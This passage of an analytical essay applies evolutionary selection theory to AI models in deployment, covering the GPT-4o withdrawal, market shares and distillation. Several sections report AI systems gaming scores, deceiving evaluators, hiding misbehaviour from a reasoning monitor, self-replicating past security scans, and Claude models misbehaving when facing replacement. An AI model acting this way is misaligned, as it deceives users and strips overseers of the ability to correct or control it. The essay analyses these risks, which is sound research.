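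These experiments test exact copying less directly than the tournaments do, because copying a recipe exactly does not produce an identical model. Training also depends on things such as the random numbers the model starts with. The experiments support the claim that selection can shift an inherited trait in a population of language models, but they don't show what would happen if the models themselves never changed.

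### When a set of models counts as a population

Dalla Riva applies Lewontin's three conditions to lines of AI models, which may inherit their structure through weights, design or training data. He adds that a line's success must depend on how the whole model performs.

His predictions about where selection leads also assume that a model's success does not depend on its rivals, which is false in the prisoner's dilemma. Gemini's habit of defecting brought it very high payoffs while there were cooperators to exploit, but almost no benefit once they had gone. Nobody could have predicted the final population from the growth factors in the first phase alone.

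Dalla Riva argues that some departures from the theory, such as engineers deliberately fixing faults and companies borrowing one another's methods, may only speed up the search for the same result. He regards a departure as serious if it changes what selection favours, which can happen if a model's rivals strongly affect its success, if users' demands shift quickly, or if developers change their goals.

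Selection also favours whatever scores well on the test. Dalla Riva notes that a recipe may improve a stand-in for the real goal while making the real result worse, for example when a model learns to exploit a flaw in the scoring. The average recipe value might then rise as steadily as it did in the bracket experiments while the models got worse at the job people wanted them to do.

### A swarm with and without mutation

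*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, by J. M. Diederik Kruijssen of the Allora Foundation, compares a group of models with mutation to one without. The foundation works on a network that combines the predictions of many separate models. The paper argues for deliberate mutation, but its group without mutation is also informative.

The models were much simpler than language models. Each predicted one number from three others by multiplying them by learned coefficients and adding a constant. The correct coefficients and constant jumped at random times, so an accurate model could suddenly become inaccurate. The unmutated group had 32 models, which differed in how strongly a setting held their coefficients close to zero. The other group consisted of copies of those models that accumulated random changes over time. Each group's combined prediction gave more weight to the models that had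 recently been more accurate. No model left either group, so selection acted only through these weights.

The best mutated model beat the best unmutated one in 82% of the 1,000 time steps, and in 70 of the 88 cases where the environment had just jumped. But the average mutated model was less accurate than the average unmutated one in 88% of the steps, which fits Hintze's point that most mutations with any effect are harmful. The combined prediction still improved because the weights shifted towards the few models that mutation had helped.

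Weighting the models differently had little effect in the unmutated group, because all 32 had learned from the same data and made similar predictions. In a longer run with 507 jumps, the unmutated model with the best recent record was also the most accurate after 258 of them, but in 170 of those cases its lead was too small to be a clear advantage. The mutated group had 168 such cases, and the lead was too small in only 6. Enlarging the unmutated group from 2 models to 128 also barely changed the accuracy of its combined prediction at the jumps.

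However, the coefficients of the unmutated models also changed, because the experiment retrained all of these models at every step on all the data so far. The comparison therefore shows what random mutation adds to models that are already learning, not what happens when every line stays fixed. Still, selection had less variation to act on among the 128 nearly identical models than between the two very different language models in the 75% tournament.

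### Fixed models and human choices

None of these AI experiments let people choose among fixed models. The tournaments came closest to exact copying, but a formula set the number of copies from game scores. Dalla Riva used test performance, and the Allora experiment used prediction error. In each case, the researchers decided in advance what would increase a model's share.

An experiment on human choice could start with several commercial models, each with a fixed prompt and settings. Researchers would measure a trait, such as how often each model agrees with a mistaken user, then offer the models to a large group of people under neutral names. Each model's use in one period would determine how many new users it was offered to in the next. At the end, the researchers would test the models again to confirm that the trait had not changed within any of them. Any change in the trait's average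 would then come entirely from changes in how much each model was used.

A second set of groups would need the same models, but with new users assigned at random, regardless of how popular each model had been. Pilgrim and colleagues used this kind of control in their simulated market. The experiment would also need many separate groups, because a model could become popular in one group by chance. If the more agreeable models consistently gained use in the first set but not in the second, that would be good evidence that selection favoured them.

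Researchers could rule out other causes, such as speed or better writing, by running one set of weights with two prompts that differ only in how readily they make the model agree. Copies of each configuration would still be exact, and any consistent difference in growth would come from the prompt.

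## How deployment choices favour some models and the traits they carry

Outside the laboratory, people decide which models spread, either directly or through software they set up. A person chatting late at night cares about different things from a purchasing department, but a trait that neither considered can still spread if the model they pick has it.

### Users, routers, buyers and governments

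The most familiar case is a user switching from one chatbot to another. Users respond to what they notice, such as speed, tone and whether an answer looks right. They may leave a model over a mistake, but only if they recognise it. Switching therefore favours apparent quality, which overlaps with real quality only as far as users can check.

For many requests, a program called a router chooses the model instead of a person. It might pick the cheapest model that scores above a set level on a quality test. Suppose models A and B both pass the test, and A costs $1.00 per million tokens while B costs $0.95. The router sends all the traffic to B. If A's owner then cuts the price to $0.90, all the traffic moves to A. If A agrees with mistaken users in 10% of cases and B does so in 50%, the ten-cent price cut lowers the average rate of such agreement across this traffic from 50% to 10%. People choosing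 for themselves would have switched gradually, and some would have stayed with B out of habit.

Companies buy models for many employees at once. A purchasing department compares price, security, where the supplier stores data and how well the product fits existing software, and employees then use whatever the contract covers. The people who choose the model often don't use it themselves, so they may never consider which of its habits employees like, and employees may have to put up with an irritating habit until the contract comes up for renewal.

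Governments can remove a model from part of the market. In February 2025, Australia's government ordered its departments to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from their devices on security grounds. Such a rule excludes models by maker, so traits found only in that maker's models become less common too, even if they have nothing to do with security. The rule may also fail to keep the models out, because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models and another company can run an exact copy under a different name.

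The developer has the most direct control because it sets the price, chooses the default and decides how long to offer a model. If the developer withdraws a model, that model's growth factor falls to zero no matter how many people want it.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the main model in ChatGPT for more than a year. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from most users' menus the same day. Many users protested that GPT-4o was warmer than its replacement, and some said they had lost a friend or a partner. The next day the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and by 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models seemed stronger than to earlier kinds of technology.

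GPT-4o's reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI had counted about 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, so that share was at most about 800,000 people. At the time of the announcement, outside developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API.

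The 0.1% figure reflects how OpenAI offered GPT-4o as well as how many users preferred it. The figure was a share of all users, but after August only paying subscribers could select GPT-4o, and they had to pick it over a newer default. In September 2025, OpenAI also began testing a router that sent emotionally sensitive messages to a GPT-5 model even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. This diverted some of the conversations in which people had grown attached to GPT-4o.

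Users' attachment to the model kept it in service after OpenAI had already decided to withdraw it. Attachment differs from popularity because it depends on how strongly people object to losing a model. Suppose two models have a million subscribers each. If withdrawing one would make 5% of its subscribers cancel and withdrawing the other would make 0.5% cancel, the developer has ten times as much reason to keep the first. But devotion among existing users doesn't necessarily bring in new ones. Altman had said in August that OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to keep older models, and by January the company was citing usage as its reason for retiring the model.

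In a theoretical paper, Lo and Zhao describe how all instances of a lineage may fail together because they share weights and infrastructure, leaving humans to choose which lineages to restore. If people mainly restore the systems that have benefited them, helpful behaviour protects a lineage when it is most vulnerable, so natural selection can favour that behaviour even if it slows the lineage's growth in normal times. GPT-4o's withdrawal was similar in that it affected every ChatGPT instance at once and support from users brought the model back, although the cause was a business decision rather than a breakdown.

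The benefit depends on how accurately people direct their support to helpful systems. Lo and Zhao find a minimum accuracy below which selection favours no helpful behaviour, because systems that contribute nothing are restored too. The protesters of August 2025 knew that they missed GPT-4o, but it is harder to tell whether the model had been good for them. OpenAI had already seen that a model could be too warm in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

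That update also limits what the case can show about exact copying. "GPT-4o" referred to a series of slightly different sets of weights, so the model that users defended in August was not identical to the one released in May 2024. The protest changed how much people used the version then in service.

### Retired weights

When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it restored an earlier version of GPT-4o. Developers can restore a model only if they have kept its file, and storing a file costs little compared with keeping a model ready for customers.

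In November 2025, Anthropic formally committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express. Its reasons included that some users value particular models, that old models interest researchers, and that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic did not commit to keeping the models in service, explaining that the cost of keeping models available to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number.

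A later decision can return a retired model to the market with its traits unchanged. In the Price equation, the model's growth factor is undefined for the period in which it returns, because its use at the start of that period was zero. It therefore counts as an arrival, even though people have used it before. If the developer published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can revive the model; otherwise, only the owner can.

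### What predicts growth

Economists have begun to measure demand on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that use of a new model typically rises quickly and levels off within weeks. Some releases mainly took customers from competing models, while others mainly generated new use. Apps also commonly used several models at once, so a model can gain a customer without a rival losing one.

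*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combined data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service. It found that the leading models were often replaced and that no model led in every kind of task. Its preliminary estimate is that a 10% price cut raises a model's use by slightly more than 10% in the short run. But OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens, compared different models and found that a 10% lower price went with less than 1% more use. The two results are compatible because expensive models are often better, which hides much of the effect of price when different models are compared.

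Capability, suitability for a task and price are thus the best-supported predictors of growth. These studies did not measure whether honest or cautious models grow faster than dishonest or reckless ones.

There is some experimental evidence that users favour flattering models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering responses became more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. They also rated those responses as better, trusted the model more and said they were more willing to use it again. Stated willingness is weaker evidence than actual use, and buyers who compare models on measured criteria may not share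 this preference, but the results suggest that models that agree too readily will be used more.

### Traits that spread by association

A trait can spread even if no one wants it and it has no effect on growth. All it needs is to be more common in the models that grow for other reasons. Suppose a model's growth factor depends only on its capability c, so that

w = a + βc

where β is the extra growth that one more unit of capability brings. For any other trait z, the constant a drops out of the covariance, and the selection term of the Price equation becomes

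Δz̄ = β Cov(c, z) / w̄

In a hypothetical example, three models have equal shares and growth factors of 1 + 0.1c, and z is the rate at which each model hides its mistakes from the user.

| Model | Capability c | Rate of hiding mistakes z | Growth factor w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The covariance of c and z is 0.167 and the average growth factor is 1.2, so the average rate of hiding mistakes rises by 0.1 × 0.167 / 1.2 = 0.014 in one period. If customers want the same thing but the rates are reversed, with 0.6 for the least capable model and 0.1 for the most capable, the average falls by 0.014.

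With so few models, the direction depends on which company happens to be ahead. Of the six ways to match the three rates to the three models, three raise the average and three lower it, and only the difference between the most and the least capable model matters. Such accidents tend to cancel out in a larger market. If a trait is unrelated to capability, chance typically produces a correlation of size 1/√(n − 1) among n equally common models, which is 0.71 for three models, 0.33 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred.

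An association may also have a lasting cause, as it did in one of the simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues. Agents in that market earned 100 units of currency for any answer and paid one unit for each token they wrote. Over 25 rounds, the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. Accuracy also fell, from 37% to 10%, although the market neither rewarded nor penalized it. Accuracy did not fall in the control without selection, so the rewriting of prompts doesn't explain the drop.

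The agents that wrote more were working through the arithmetic. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between length and accuracy was 0.82. It was almost as high in the control, so it came from the underlying language model and not from the market. The agents were not gaming the rules either, since they didn't know how the market paid them and had no feedback or memory of earlier rounds.

A mechanical link like this one will probably reappear in the next set of models, but a correlation that exists only because of which company is ahead may reverse when another company takes the lead. Telling the two apart requires evidence from many models or a controlled experiment on a single trait.

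Exact copying strengthens selection by association, because each model spreads or shrinks as a whole. A customer who wants model 3's capability must also take its habit of hiding mistakes, so customers may spread the habit even if they dislike it. If the habit reduces growth, so that w = 1 + 0.1c − 0.2z, the growth factors are 1.08, 1.16 and 1.18. Model 3 still grows fastest, and the average rate of hiding mistakes still rises by 0.006. The average would fall only if the penalty exceeded about 0.36 per unit of z.

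### Breeders and their stock

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that people may be able to keep bad traits out of AI by choosing which models spread. They are responding to Hendrycks's argument that competition will produce selfish AI. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and it has produced many meek, obedient animals because breeders kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and feral when it has escaped that control. They think blind selection, in which no one chooses, tends to produce selfishness and a drive for dominance.

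A framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith arranges cases of evolution by how closely they resemble the textbook kind. One marginal case is a population in which some members reproduce more than others but nothing creates new variation, which describes most computer viruses. Selection among exactly copied AI models is also marginal by that classification, but this doesn't limit how much each model's share of the population can change.

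The comparison with breeding fits several of the channels well. A developer that retires a model is like a breeder culling stock, and a government that bans one does the same on a larger scale. Markets can also reward safety. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete fiercely and flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand safety. *The Selfish Machine*, a later essay by Boudry (2025), adds that companies rush to correct chatbots that behave dangerously, and that some models became so cautious that customers complained.

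Boudry and Friederich argue that selfishness and a hunger for power have no built-in advantage as long as people do the selecting and want other traits. They note that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, since armies may select them for being lethal, just as some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness.

Two differences weaken the comparison with dog breeding, however. First, a breeder can cross a strong dog with a gentle one and keep the puppies that are both, while a customer who wants one model's capability and another's honesty has to wait for a developer to build a model with both. Second, a breeder decides about a whole litter, but no one chooses the overall mix of AI models in use, which results from separate choices by users, buyers and routers.

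### The dispute over evolvable AI

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 PNAS paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without such control. The distinction resembles that between domesticated and feral populations, but Müller and colleagues find it much less reassuring.

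Their main reason is that AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains in its summary of the paper. By contrast, a cow bred to give more milk is no harder to keep in a field. In the terms used above, capability c might be associated with a trait z that makes a system harder to control, in which case everyone who pays for c would also be spreading z.

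In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry disputes the association. Chess programs have far surpassed the best human players after decades of selection for strength, and they are no harder to control than before. This is a fair counterexample to a general law, but chess programs only play chess, while customers now pay for AI systems that can write code and act on other computers. Whether capability and controllability go together among such systems depends on Cov(c, z), which neither side measures.

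Müller and colleagues also object that no central breeder exists. Users, hobbyists and rival companies all choose, and anyone can copy and modify a model with published weights. A company may select for docility while the platforms that use its models select for whatever holds people's attention. Boudry answers that most domestication had no central breeder either. Thousands of farmers and dog owners followed their own preferences, often without a plan, and produced many different breeds instead of one selfish type. Boudry compares a model that people choose because it is addictive to a cigarette. Such a model may do great harm, but the harm comes from human intentions such as making a profit.

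The disagreement is partly about words. Boudry grants that such selection may cause social harm but objects to calling the result "selfish" or blaming blind evolution. We can measure whether the average AI system is becoming more addictive without settling this, because the selection term is the same whether a profit-seeking platform or an unplanned process produced the growth factors. Boudry's point about variety matters more in practice, because separate groups of users can keep several types in use.

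In ecosystem scenarios, no one's preferences restrain what spreads. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which systems did so by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. It also warns that imperfect attempts at control select for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

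That warning holds even if every copy is exact. Suppose 990 copies of one model and ten of another are running without permission, and a security scan finds and removes every copy of the first but only half the copies of the second. The five remaining copies all belong to the model that is harder to find. That model has gone from 1% of the population to all of it, although no copy has become better at hiding. Boudry agrees that people should ban such self-replicating agents, but expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe.

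In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings useful but say regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose an assessment that covers both the model and the whole system around it.

### Judging by behaviour

People choosing between models can keep a trait out only if they can detect it. Müller and colleagues argue in their reply that testing of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic": testers see how a system behaves but not what produces the behaviour. Such tests easily miss rare disasters. If a model fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no such failure. At a million tasks a day, the same model would fail this way about ten times daily.

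In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders have always worked this way. For thousands of years, they chose dogs by looks and temperament without knowing about genes. This sometimes went wrong. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Once people had learned which potatoes were poisonous, they could stop planting them. AI models pose a harder problem if a trait appears only under conditions that testers didn't think of. The two language models in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, behaved alike until most matches became very short.

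A model might also behave well because it is being tested. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI system that understands how people select it and hides its selfish aims. They object that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain, and that it would count as Darwinian only if selfishness built up gradually over many generations without developers noticing. This is a sound objection to the claim that selection creates selfishness, but it does not cover a market in which one existing model is already deceptive, for whatever reason, and gains users because of it. That model can spread without any gradual build-up of selfishness.

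In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that deceptive language models have nothing to gain, because their future propagation does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. GPT-4o suggests that conversational behaviour in general can matter in this way, since how it talked to people affected how long OpenAI kept it running, and it did not need to want that outcome. But that example concerns warmth rather than deception, and Boudry makes a better argument in the earlier essay. When developers catch a model deceiving people, they retrain it or select against it, so deception has so far harmed a model's prospects. The evidence for this comes from deception that somebody noticed, and a deceptive habit that goes unnoticed carries no such penalty.

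### When deception adds to growth

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the April 2026 paper by Kenneth Harris, AI systems design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each one receives. Harris then supposes that people's decisions respond both to real capability and to success in deceiving the evaluators:

fitness = contribution of capability + contribution of deception

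The result depends on some strong assumptions. Fitness has an upper limit. Capability and deception vary independently, so a deceptive system is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. Every system also has some fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only makes more copies of itself. Under these conditions, average fitness approaches the highest value any design can reach. Because fitness is the sum of a capability term and a deception term, the population approaches both the highest possible capability and the most deception that evaluators will reward. Locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, so exact copying preserves the deception once it has appeared.

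The outcome is less certain among a fixed set of models, where deception spreads only if the model with the highest total growth factor happens to be deceptive. Suppose an honest model has a growth factor of 1.30, all of it from capability. A deceptive rival gets 1.15 from capability and 0.10 from deception, for a total of 1.25. The honest model wins and deception disappears from use. If deception added 0.20 instead, the rival would win with a total of 1.35, and average capability would fall. Harris's result requires a third model that combines a capability of 1.30 with a deception bonus of 0.20, which exact copying can't produce.

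Harris's model is highly simplified, as the paper acknowledges. It leaves out communication between AI systems and the ways humans adjust to what they observe. Boudry describes one such adjustment, in which developers detect deception and retrain their models. If this works well enough, the contribution of deception becomes negative and the model's conclusion reverses.

Lo and Zhao examine what happens when people punish bad behaviour but judge it imperfectly. Weak penalties don't deter it, and very strong ones can make looking compliant or evading control work better than complying. Genuine compliance has the advantage only when penalties are of intermediate strength. They cite a 2025 experiment in which developers penalised a model for misbehaviour that was visible in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

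Careful evaluation of AI systems takes time and money, but everyone benefits from the better systems that result, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others, as users do when they pick whichever chatbot feels best. Lo and Zhao find that if the benefits are shared equally, people who evaluate do worse than those who don't, and the pressure on AI systems to be helpful fades.

Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. A system that never faces a human evaluator gains nothing from fooling one, though it may still exploit flaws in the test. Routers that compare prices and test scores already work somewhat like this. But an objective criterion protects only the qualities it measures. The token price in the market of Pilgrim and colleagues was objective, and agents could not have used persuasion to get around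 it, yet by the end nine in ten answers were wrong.

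## How much variety the AI market holds

Selection among existing AI models can change the market average only if the models differ. In the four-model market, the average rate of agreeing with mistaken users rose by 0.019 in one period. If each model's rate and growth factor were half as far from their market averages, the covariance would fall to a quarter, because it multiplies those two distances, and the average rate would rise by only 0.005. If only the rates were half as far from average, the rise would be 0.010.

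How strongly selection can act on the real market depends on how many models share the work and how differently they behave. Models with a common ancestor or teacher may behave alike even when rival companies sell them.

### The effective number of models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models in a snapshot of Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. The most downloaded was an image classifier that detects explicit pictures. The total counts a file that nobody has opened the same as one that serves millions of people, so it shows very little about the variety in use.

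The effective number of models corrects for this by weighting each model by its share. It equals one divided by the sum of the squared shares. For the four-model market, with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. The effective number is 1/0.30, or about 3.3, so the market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 models of equal size. The sum of squares is also the chance that two randomly chosen units of use, such as two tokens, come from the same model. Competition authorities call this sum the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to judge whether a few companies dominate a market.

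Models with very little use hardly affect the effective number. If a thousand new models together took 0.1% of use, the count would rise from 4 to 1,004, but the effective number would rise only from 3.33 to 3.34.

### Shares of use in late 2026

Companies rarely publish how much work each of their models does, so most available figures cover whole services or companies. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) measures share by web visits, as estimated by the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb. Graphite's estimate, reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), also uses Similarweb data but adds sessions in mobile apps. OpenRouter, the marketplace for software developers, publishes figures for its own traffic. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* gives the two largest start-ups'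 combined share of revenue.

| Measure of use | Date | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits to seven chatbots, worldwide | October 2026 | ChatGPT, 56.6% | 2.5 |
| Web visits to the same seven, United States | October 2026 | ChatGPT, 62.9% | 2.2 |
| Web and app sessions on six chatbots | September 2026 | ChatGPT, over 81% | 1.5 |
| Requests on OpenRouter, by developer | Week of 19 October 2026 | DeepSeek, 26.5% | 6.1 |
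| Revenue of AI start-ups | By May 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, 89% together | At most 2.5 |

The revenue figure is an upper limit because it assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic split their 89% equally and that every other start-up is tiny. It also leaves out Google, which isn't a start-up.

Estimates of ChatGPT's share differ widely. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that it had dropped below half, but on Momentic's figures its share of web visits never fell below 53.7%. Graphite's figure is much higher because it includes app use. Momentic's numbers imply about 5.9 billion web visits to ChatGPT in September, while Graphite counted 61 billion web and app sessions. If the two firms define visits and sessions similarly, about nine in ten ChatGPT sessions were in an app. Both sets of figures exclude Meta AI and the large Chinese assistants, such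 as Doubao, and including them would raise the effective number.

The chatbot market has become more varied since 2025. The effective number of chatbots, measured by web visits, rose from 1.6 in May 2025 to 2.6 in April 2026 and was 2.5 in October. ChatGPT had almost as many visits in October 2026 as a year earlier, but its share fell by 16.5 percentage points because visits to Gemini more than doubled and visits to Claude grew more than sixfold.

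Variety also differs between countries. In September 2026, the same seven chatbots had an effective number of 2.0 in Britain, where ChatGPT received 68% of visits, and 3.2 in Russia, where DeepSeek received nearly a third. If selection runs separately in each country, a model that is losing share worldwide may still be gaining it in some countries.

### Developers, businesses and spending

OpenRouter's customers choose from a much wider range, but they are a small and unusual part of the market. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), which tracks spending by American businesses, found that 6.4% of those that pay for AI use a routing platform like OpenRouter.

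Many businesses already pay more than one AI supplier. In August 2026, 43.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI. Customers of routing platforms made up 3.6% of all businesses and 6.4% of those that pay for AI, which implies that about 56% of businesses pay for some AI. Since the Anthropic and OpenAI shares add up to almost 84%, at least a quarter of all businesses must pay both. These businesses can move work from one company's models to the other's without finding a new supplier, so selection may act faster among them than among businesses with a single contract.

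Anthropic ranks ahead of OpenAI by revenue. In a filing, Anthropic reported $81 billion in run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put the equivalent figure for OpenAI at $50 billion, or about $70 billion by Anthropic's accounting method. Anthropic records the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Anthropic has about 54% of their combined revenue if both are measured by its method, or 62% by the companies' own figures. Claude had only about a fifth as many web visits as ChatGPT in October.

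On OpenRouter, the gap between tokens and money is even larger. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) groups traffic by the company whose servers run the models. On 27 November, DeepSeek handled 16.7% of the tokens and received 3.9% of the estimated spending, while OpenAI handled 4.9% of the tokens and received 26.4% of the spending. That comes to about $0.16 per million tokens for DeepSeek and $4 for OpenAI. A habit found only in OpenAI's models would therefore count more than five times as much in an average weighted by spending as in one weighted by tokens.

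These shares can also change quickly, so even an accurate snapshot of this part of the market may be a poor guide to the following month. Over the previous seven days, Tencent's share of tokens had fallen from about 47% to 12.5%, and DeepSeek's had risen from about 3% to 16.7%. With Tencent at 47%, the effective number of hosting companies can't have been above 4.6, and a week later it was about 16.

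A company's market share covers more than one model. ChatGPT combines several models, and Ramp found that businesses divide their work between the most capable models and cheaper ones. If each chatbot divided its use equally among three models, the 2.5 effective chatbots would amount to 7.5 effective models.

OpenRouter publishes figures for individual models. Its ten most-used models in one week of late October had an effective number of 6.6, and including the smaller ones would raise it. For example, if those ten handled only half of all tokens, the effective number would be between 21 and 27. But the two most-used models were versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one dated 10 September and the other 17 October. Treating them as one model lowers the figure for the top ten to 4.3. Which figure is better depends on how differently the two versions behave, which we can't tell from their shared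 name.

### Common ancestors

Many models on public repositories are fine-tunes, which developers make by training an existing model further, usually on a smaller set of examples. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 recorded links between a fine-tune and its parent on Hugging Face. They also counted 119,795,843 pairs of siblings, meaning two fine-tunes of the same parent. Together these figures give the effective number of parents. A parent with n fine-tunes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of siblings among them, so the sum of n² over all parents is

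2 × 119,795,843 + 191,072 ≈ 239.8 million

Dividing the square of 191,072 by this sum gives 152, so the fine-tunes are as concentrated as if 152 parents had each produced the same number.

The number of separate families is probably smaller, because about a fifth of the fine-tunes came from a model that was itself a fine-tune. The Hugging Face records also omit some links between related models. Laufer and colleagues note that Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, two sizes of one model, count as unrelated because each has its own entry as a base model. About nine in ten models on the site have no recorded fine-tuning parent, but many may be undocumented descendants or may have been altered in other ways.

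Descendants also receive many of the downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a 2025 study of Hugging Face, attributes 21% of downloads to models made by supervised fine-tuning and 16% to models made by continued pretraining (further training on large amounts of text). Another 4% went to quantized models, which store rounded weights to save memory. Rounding is a small mutation, since the new file is not an exact copy of the old one.

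Common ancestry makes similar behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family resemble each other more than random pairs do, and that two siblings are on average more alike than a parent and its child. They suggest that fine-tuning tends to push models in the same direction. For example, base models often list many languages, while their descendants more often list only English. However, they measured similarity in the labels and documentation attached to each model, and two fine-tunes with nearly identical labels can respond very differently to a user who is wrong.

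### Distillation between rivals

Rival models can also become more alike when one company trains its model on the outputs of another's, which is known as distillation. The student model may have a different owner, architecture and weights, but its training rewards it for answering as its teacher would.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report in November. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with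 the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The variety on OpenRouter could depend heavily on how similar distillation makes models to each other. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models received 31% of requests in the October week, and OpenAI's received 18.5%. If distillation had made all of these models identical in some trait, they would count as one type for that trait, and the effective number would fall from 6.1 to about 3.3. This is an extreme case, since a student model's developer usually trains it further, with its own preferences about tone and safety. The resemblance may therefore be much weaker in those traits than in mathematics.

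Partial distillation would still weaken later selection. Suppose the developers of models 2, 3 and 4 in the four-model market each trained their model halfway towards model 1, which agrees with mistaken users least often. The four models' rates would become 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.35, and the average would drop from 0.22 to 0.16. In the Price equation, that drop would be part of the transmission term. If flattery attracted users as before, selection would raise the average by only 0.005 in the next period, because every gap between the models would be half as large.

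### Similar mistakes and similar prose

In direct tests, models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

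At least one model was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but customers who moved them all to the best model would get correct answers to only 90.5%. To do better, they would have to know in advance which model to ask about each question.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency in two public collections of test results, covering 349 and 71 models, and in a test of 20 models on résumés. More accurate models had more errors in common. Some of the overlap had an obvious cause. For example, two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of such cases, although neither company had announced any connection between the two models. The public record of model ancestry may therefore omit some closely related models.

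Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that asking all three models is only slightly more informative than asking one. However, part of such a correlation comes from the events themselves. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would make identical errors, so their errors would correlate perfectly even if they had no sources in common. The comparison with people is also rough because the human figures come from earlier research.

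Whether models also write alike is less certain. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that they give very similar answers to open-ended requests, and its best-known example was that metaphors about time fell into two groups. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the example with several methods, all of which contradicted the two-group description. They also objected that the original study had compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether the "hivemind" is real.

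### Why models can agree on facts and differ in conduct

Most factual questions have one right answer and a few popular wrong ones. Developers train on much of the same public text and want their models to do well on the same tests, so their models tend to learn the same facts and often the same misconceptions.

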